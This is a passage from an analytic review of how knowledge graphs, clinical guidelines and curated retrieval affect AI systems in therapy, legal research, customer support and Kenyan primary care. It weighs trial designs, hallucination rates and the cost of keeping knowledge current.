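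An earlier study of the app has the same weakness. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025) followed 244 NHS patients in group therapy. The 150 who signed up for the app attended more sessions, dropped out less and recovered more often than the 94 who did their exercises on worksheets. Limbic's researchers checked whether the groups differed in age, gender, waiting time or initial symptoms, but not in willingness to do homework, which probably affects both whether patients try a new app and how well therapy works for them.

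The same study shows how lenient a definition of "recovery" can be. Patients count as recovered if they start at 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or at 8 or more on a similar anxiety questionnaire, and finish below both thresholds. A patient who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 therefore counts as recovered if their final anxiety score is below 8. "Reliable recovery" also requires a drop of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the anxiety questionnaire. In its announcement, Limbic describes the newer figures only as recovery rates.

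Limbic's researchers randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either the app or a PDF workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, the app group opened its material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, yet overall symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. Anxiety fell more among people who used the app's personalized features than among the workbook group, but those people had again chosen to use the features rather than being randomly assigned to them. The app caused no increase in harmful events.

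That trial compared an app with a workbook, so it doesn't measure what the layer adds to a language model. But it shows that better engagement doesn't always reduce symptoms more, and that a good set of exercises may provide much of the benefit in any format. To measure the layer's effect, Limbic could give every user the same exercises, switch the layer off for a random half, and compare rates of reliable recovery. It would have to keep the risk checks on for everyone.

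Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, lists other questions the *Nature Medicine* study leaves open, including how long improvements last, how many users drop out and which patients don't benefit. It also notes that the lead researchers work for Limbic, the company that built the system. Limbic has an obvious interest in the results, but the blinded ratings offer some protection against bias because the raters didn't know which transcripts came from its product. The app analysis offers much less protection because researchers had to decide how to measure exposure and where to divide high from low.

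### A graph that decides what the model may do

Limbic's layer is only partly explicit. C-Mind, a system from Tao, Fenn and colleagues, is closer to the grounding layer CREST's supporters have in mind, because a clinical knowledge graph governs the language model. Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026) summarizes their preprint. The graph, which has 354 nodes and covers eight kinds of psychotherapy, handles clinical decisions such as which treatment suits a patient and when to stop, while the language model handles the wording.

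| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 117 written patient cases | 99.1% went to care that fits the guidelines |
| 18 high-risk cases | C-Mind detected all 18 and halted the model in 16 |
| 277 probes designed to defeat the crisis detector | It caught 96.7% of crises and correctly passed 95.4% of the rest |
| 600 dialogues about suicidal thoughts from an outside collection | It raised an alarm at or before the critical turn in 98.5% |
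| Repeatability of decision paths | 99.1% |

The 99.1 percent result on the written cases represents 116 of 117, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 95 to nearly 100 percent, so it is good even allowing for chance. The test of high-risk cases is much smaller. C-Mind imposed a hard stop in 16 of 18 cases, or 89 percent, with an interval of about 67 to 97 percent. In the other two, it recognized the danger but did not impose a hard stop. That might be acceptable if the model then gave a crisis number, but disastrous if it returned to a breathing exercise.

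The 98.5 percent on suicidal dialogues is hard to interpret by itself. A program that raised an alarm at the first word of every conversation would score 100 percent. The probes are more informative because they measure false alarms too, and there C-Mind wrongly raised one in 4.6 percent of the cases without a crisis. That would add up in ordinary use, where crises are rare. If one conversation in a hundred involved a crisis, the share of alarms that were right would be

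$$\frac{0.967\times0.01}{0.967\times0.01+0.046\times0.99}\approx 17.5\%$$

In 10,000 conversations, C-Mind would send clinicians about 552 alarms and miss three crises. Only 97 of the alarms would be real, so more than four in five would be false. The researchers made the probes difficult on purpose, so the false alarm rate on ordinary messages is probably lower. A service might accept even this rate, since a needless call from a nurse does far less harm than a missed suicide risk. But people who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring alarms altogether.

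The repeatability figure applies only to identical input. Two patients who describe the same problem in different words get the same care only if the language component matches both descriptions to the same node.

C-Mind's developers could also reconstruct 100 percent of its decisions and trace all 354 nodes to a source. These figures follow largely from the design, as does the finding that 100 percent of paths in graph-constrained reasoning are real. This traceability helps engineers find faulty rules. But if the model misread "I'm done with all this" as a remark about work, it would apply a correct rule to the wrong situation, and a reviewer would have to go back to the patient's words to see the mistake.

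Without the graph, the language model delivered an unsolicited clinical monologue on every turn and sometimes offered diagnoses and advice about medication. With the graph, monologues fell to 9 percent of turns, and the diagnoses and medication advice disappeared. Yesil Science concludes that safety comes from constraining models, not from training larger ones, and that prompts can't keep a chatbot safe. Comparing a model with the graph to one without it can't establish either claim. Testing them would require models of several sizes and a carefully written prompt. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt would remove at least some of the premature diagnoses.

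All of C-Mind's evidence comes from written cases, prepared dialogues and simulated patients. A written case normally includes the details that decide the right treatment, which makes routing much easier. A real patient may not mention their drinking until the fourth session, or may deny suicidal thoughts because they fear going to hospital.

Another design gathers those facts by using a graph to steer a diagnostic interview. The graph holds criteria from DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. One agent uses it to reason about the evidence and choose what to ask, and another handles empathy. The task suits a graph well because psychiatrists have already written down the criteria that separate, say, bipolar disorder from depression. In tests on three common conditions, the system was better than other language model methods at finding the criteria that decide a diagnosis and at telling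 similar disorders apart. But many of the patients were simulated, and simulated patients usually answer the questions they are asked. The score for finding deciding criteria also depends on the same manual that guides the interview, so it measures how faithfully the system applies the manual more than whether it understands the patient.

Studies of systems that combine several safeguards rarely measure what each one contributes. In tests that removed the parts of one counseling system in turn, retrieved clinical material mainly improved the quality of replies, while fixed routing of dangerous messages mainly improved safety. If this holds more widely, adding a better guideline to the prompt cannot replace a separate crisis check.

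### Guidelines and research findings in the prompt

A simpler approach adds clinical knowledge to the model's prompt and leaves the model in control of the output. Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, tried this on case formulation, a therapist's account of why a person's problems arose and what keeps them going. They built a graph from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. A clinical psychologist then wrote 25 fictional cases about parents under stress.

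For each case, a program looked in the graph for relations that closely matched the text. It kept those with a similarity above 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and summarized them as findings from earlier research. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote formulations under four conditions, and a human expert provided a fifth set:

| | Basic prompt | Prompt that asks for personalization |
|---|---|---|
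| No graph | Control | Personalization only |
| Findings from the graph | Graph only | Graph and personalization |

This layout answers a question that Limbic's trial can't. If *C*, *P*, *G* and *GP* are the average ratings in the four cells, the effect of the graph is

$$\tfrac12\big[(G-C)+(GP-P)\big]$$

Both differences compare the same model on the same cases, with and without the graph. The layout can also show whether the graph helps less when the prompt already asks the model to consider the individual.

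Yokotani and colleagues conclude that giving such graphs to experienced therapists may improve their formulations. The experiment gave the graph to Claude, and none of the five groups consisted of therapists using the graph, so this conclusion goes beyond what was tested. A therapist might ignore findings that Claude works into its text, or might already know them. The cases were few and fictional, and the psychologist who wrote them also judged whether the graph's citations were appropriate. The strict similarity threshold may also be a weakness in practice, because a patient with an unusual problem may match nothing in the graph.

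*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for conversation. It uses transcripts of role-play sessions between licensed therapists and clients to test how well models can emulate the therapist, with and without retrieved CBT guidelines. The therapist's replies provide a fixed reference, but comparing against them can penalize a good reply that differs. The model also responds in a conversation that a professional has already steered, so it never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

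In cancer care, the difficulty is often the length of the patient's history. One system turns years of records into a graph of dated events and aligns it with a second graph that contains the treatment guideline. A model then writes a summary and a recommendation for the oncologist. On Chinese cancer records and a public collection of American hospital records, this worked better than ordinary graph retrieval or giving the full record to a long-context model. MedGUIDE, by contrast, supplies a short case that includes every relevant fact.

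The cancer system's developers support their results with a scoring procedure that correlates highly with oncologists' assessments. The correlation shows that the procedure ranks answers much as the oncologists do, but its scores could still be consistently too high or too low. If oncologists rated three recommendations 1, 2 and 3 out of 5 and the procedure rated them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be perfect. A hospital could use such scores to choose the better of two systems, but would need the oncologists' own ratings to decide whether either was safe to use.

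### Whether explanations help experts catch mistakes

Supporters of grounding often argue that it lets an expert check a system's reasons and correct its errors, which matters a great deal when a clinician supervises an AI. Limbic announced in August 2026 that its AI voice agent would conduct CBT sessions by telephone for patients of Medicare, the US health program mainly for older people. Licensed clinicians are to review the content, receive safety alerts and take over when necessary. The trial's blinded ratings of text chats don't show how well those clinicians will notice a bad session.

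The raters in that trial judged whether a session had a sound clinical rationale. C-Mind's developers measured whether each decision had a record. Roy and colleagues asked experts whether explanations were useful. These measures are reasonable, but an expert can like an explanation and be able to trace it without getting any better at spotting errors.

A direct test would plant mistakes in some of the system's replies and have clinicians review them with or without explanations. Here is an invented result for 100 replies, 20 of which contain a mistake:

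| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Good replies wrongly rejected | 16 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 78% | 85% |
| Clinicians who found the material useful | 50% | 80% |

The clinicians like the explanations, and their verdicts become more accurate overall. But they catch fewer mistakes, because the explanations make them more willing to accept all advice, good or bad. The results of a study that reported only satisfaction or overall accuracy would support a change that lets more errors reach patients. This worry is realistic because GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations in the UK AI Security Institute's test when it could also read the other model's reasoning.

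Such a test should include different kinds of mistakes. An explanation that cites the bleeding rule could help a pharmacist notice that the system missed the exception for diclofenac gel, because the pharmacist can compare the rule with the patient's prescription. It would help much less if the system had misheard the drug's name, because the conclusion would still be consistent with the rule. To catch that mistake, the pharmacist would also need to see what the patient said.

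Researchers could add a third group of clinicians who read a plausible explanation that had no influence on the answer. If this group caught as many mistakes as clinicians who read a faithful explanation, the benefit would come from being reminded of the guideline, and a hospital could get the same benefit by displaying the guideline next to every reply.

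## Evidence from systems in use

Companies that run grounded systems can measure their effects on real work, but they rarely switch off a single component and hold the rest fixed to see what it contributed, as researchers can in an experiment. Published results cover systems in legal research, customer support and primary care.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Westlaw, curate databases that American lawyers have long used to look up cases. In 2023 and 2024, both companies added AI tools that retrieve documents from these collections and answer questions with citations. The documents are text, not triples, but editors also record relations between them. Westlaw's KeyCite system, for example, puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed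 that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. The set had four parts:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions on which the law had changed or differed between courts
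- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Legal experts graded every answer by hand, and another grader, working separately on 48 of them, agreed with 85 percent of the labels. In this table, the last column follows from the others:

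| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. Much of the advantage of the two Thomson Reuters tools came from answering less often, and when they did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a false statement.

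The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the cause of each error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20 percent of those from Westlaw's tool. Sixty-one percent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers involved reasoning errors, often when it had retrieved relevant documents. Ask Practical Law AI generated the claim that courts still apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court discarded that standard in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

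Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations but left out any case that editors had marked with a red flag. If so, the flag was correct but made the error harder for a lawyer to catch, because the tool omitted the flagged citation and kept the false claim.

The first version of the study drew objections because it compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, the researchers responded by adding Westlaw's main AI research tool in an update. That tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Another objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues reply that they wanted to check whether retrieval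 had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors claimed, not to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, which could well be lower.

The percentages are now out of date, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it foolish to cite them against current products. No published retest of the same tools seems to exist. Vaquill, a competitor, reports that LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026 and that Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal. It also reports that Westlaw declined to take part in an independent benchmark by Vals AI in 2025 and that Lexis withdrew.

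Newer tools have not ended the problem. According to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court in April 2026 found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. But one brief can't establish an error rate, and the lawyer may have introduced some of the errors.

### LinkedIn's graph of support tickets

LinkedIn built a knowledge graph from past customer service tickets. When a new question arrives, the system identifies its topic, retrieves the related part of the graph and writes an answer from it. The graph keeps each problem linked to its solution, whereas plain text retrieval would cut tickets into passages and could separate the two.

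In offline tests, the system beat its baseline by 77.6 percent on mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the results the right item appears:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}$$

Each question scores 1 if the right ticket comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. The average cannot exceed 1, so a 77.6% improvement means the baseline scored at most 1/1.776, or about 0.56. That is slightly better than always putting the right ticket second, so the baseline left a lot of room for improvement. The answers also came closer to the reference answers, gaining 0.32 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

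LinkedIn's customer service team used the system for about six months, and the median time to resolve an issue fell by 28.6 percent, a saving that a benchmark could not have measured.

How much of the saving can be attributed to the tool depends on how LinkedIn decided who used it. If LinkedIn assigned staff or tickets at random, the tool is the most likely explanation. If the most enthusiastic staff adopted it first, or the tickets became easier, some of the saving would have happened anyway. Similarly, users' motivation may explain the recovery rates among people who used Limbic's therapy app.

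Even with perfect random assignment, the comparison would measure the effect of the whole tool, including the language model and the convenience of a drafted answer. To isolate the graph's effect, LinkedIn would need another group using the same model with ordinary text retrieval. The offline test suggests that the graph found better tickets than the baseline, but it doesn't show how much time better retrieval saves. A quickly closed ticket may also contain a wrong answer, and a median gives little information about the hardest cases.

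### Local guidelines in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is a simple case of expert rules in a prompt. The clinics are mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Whenever an officer finishes a field in the notes during a visit, such as the diagnosis or medication, GPT-4o reviews the record and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may overrule. The prompt contains a summary of relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of each color.

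*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated 5,666 of the visits. In the main period of the study, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57 percent without it. Both rates are high partly because the raters were strict, and the raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

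A later randomized trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. The rate was 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but too small to detect a modest benefit. However, expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool.

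Neither study included a group whose tool ran GPT-4o without the guidelines, so none of this effect can be confidently credited to them. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A general model could have learned from its training that a heart murmur needs investigation, though it would be less likely to have learned which drugs a Nairobi clinic stocks.

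The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, treatment of high blood pressure, or detection of malnutrition, although clear written guidelines should help most with conditions like these. This is weak evidence because some of the groups were small, with only 59 patients receiving malaria drugs, so the trial could have missed useful effects.

How Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, treatment errors were 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached officers, showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues, and recognized those who used the tool well. The reduction rose to 13 percent. Penda had also made the tool faster and refined its prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

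Officers can also ignore good advice. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases and partly in 573. A better guideline in the prompt would not help patients whose officers disregarded the advice.

Penda's earlier experience provides more direct evidence about rules. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees for some common conditions to its medical records. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 percent to more than 90 percent. Other quality programs ran at the same time, so the trees don't account for all of the increase, and adherence doesn't measure whether patients recovered. The trees also covered too few of the situations that officers meet in a day, so Penda turned to a language model.

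The newer tool misses problems that a rule could catch. In one case, it failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is contraindicated in the first trimester of pregnancy. A program with a list of such drugs would flag every prescription for one of them, as long as the record mentioned the pregnancy.

With little effort, Penda could test what the guidelines add to AI Consult's advice by using the tool's "shadow mode", in which the model reviews a visit but the officer sees no warnings. Penda could run the model twice on the same notes, with and without the guideline summary, and have physicians judge the warnings that differ. To measure the guidelines' effect on care, Penda would have to assign the two versions to officers at random. If the guidelines account for half of the tool's effect, that trial would need about four times as many visits as one comparing the full tool with no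 tool, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

### Who keeps the knowledge up to date

Experiments usually use a fixed version of a graph or rule book, but anyone who runs a system for years has to keep paying experts to revise it. Thomson Reuters says in its marketing that more than 650 attorney editors create and maintain the collection of over 90,000 documents behind Ask Practical Law AI, or about one editor for every 140 documents. The tool still gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the test questions, largely because the collection didn't cover them.

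Published costs tend to cover computing and omit the experts' work. Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the language model at four US cents per patient, or roughly $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. They note that the total cost of ownership would be higher. It would include the staff who wrote and tested the prompts, and the coaching that Korom and colleagues consider essential. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) lists graph maintenance among the costs of deployment but gives no figure, and leaves automatic updates from new support cases to future work. Even reviewing one airline's refund policy for AWS's Automated Reasoning checks took several hours.

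Some knowledge also changes without warning. A court can overturn a rule overnight, while a clinical guideline may stand for years and then change in several places at once. Penda's officers asked for updated Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and for current guidelines on pregnancy. A system with an old rule will keep applying it, and the experiments with false and outdated facts showed that the model often fails to correct such errors.

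Finding everything that a change affects is harder than recording the change. Lexis+ AI wrongly described the undue burden standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. But the passage it relied on describes *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has overturned. An editor who flagged only *Casey* would leave the outdated passage in *Reynolds* unflagged. A knowledge graph could help find such passages if it recorded which cases they depend on, but someone would have to create and check those links.

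A change to the ontology can spread further. Suppose a hospital's graph has a single entry for diclofenac, and its pharmacists want to exempt the gel from the bleeding rule. They have to split the entry into gel and tablets, then decide which of the old triples apply to each. They also have to check every rule and stored query that mentions diclofenac. A query for the old entry might return nothing, and a program that treats missing facts as false would then report no interaction for the tablets either. Old patient records that list only "diclofenac" can't be sorted automatically, so a person has to look up what each patient took or the program has to assume the riskier form.

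When a language model builds the graph from documents, people have less to write but more to check. The model might reduce "avoid ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor advises it" to "ibuprofen, must not be taken with, warfarin", losing the exception. It might also merge two drugs with similar names, giving each the other's warnings. Even at the 99.2 percent accuracy that Garrido-Merchán and Puente found for facts written from memory, a graph of 100,000 facts would contain about 800 errors.

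A graph of support tickets can contain bad advice even when the extraction is accurate, because the employee who closed a ticket may have been wrong or the product may have changed since. If the system's answers then go into new tickets, the same mistake can enter the graph again and appear to be confirmed. Storing the source of every triple makes such mistakes easier to trace and remove once an editor has noticed one.
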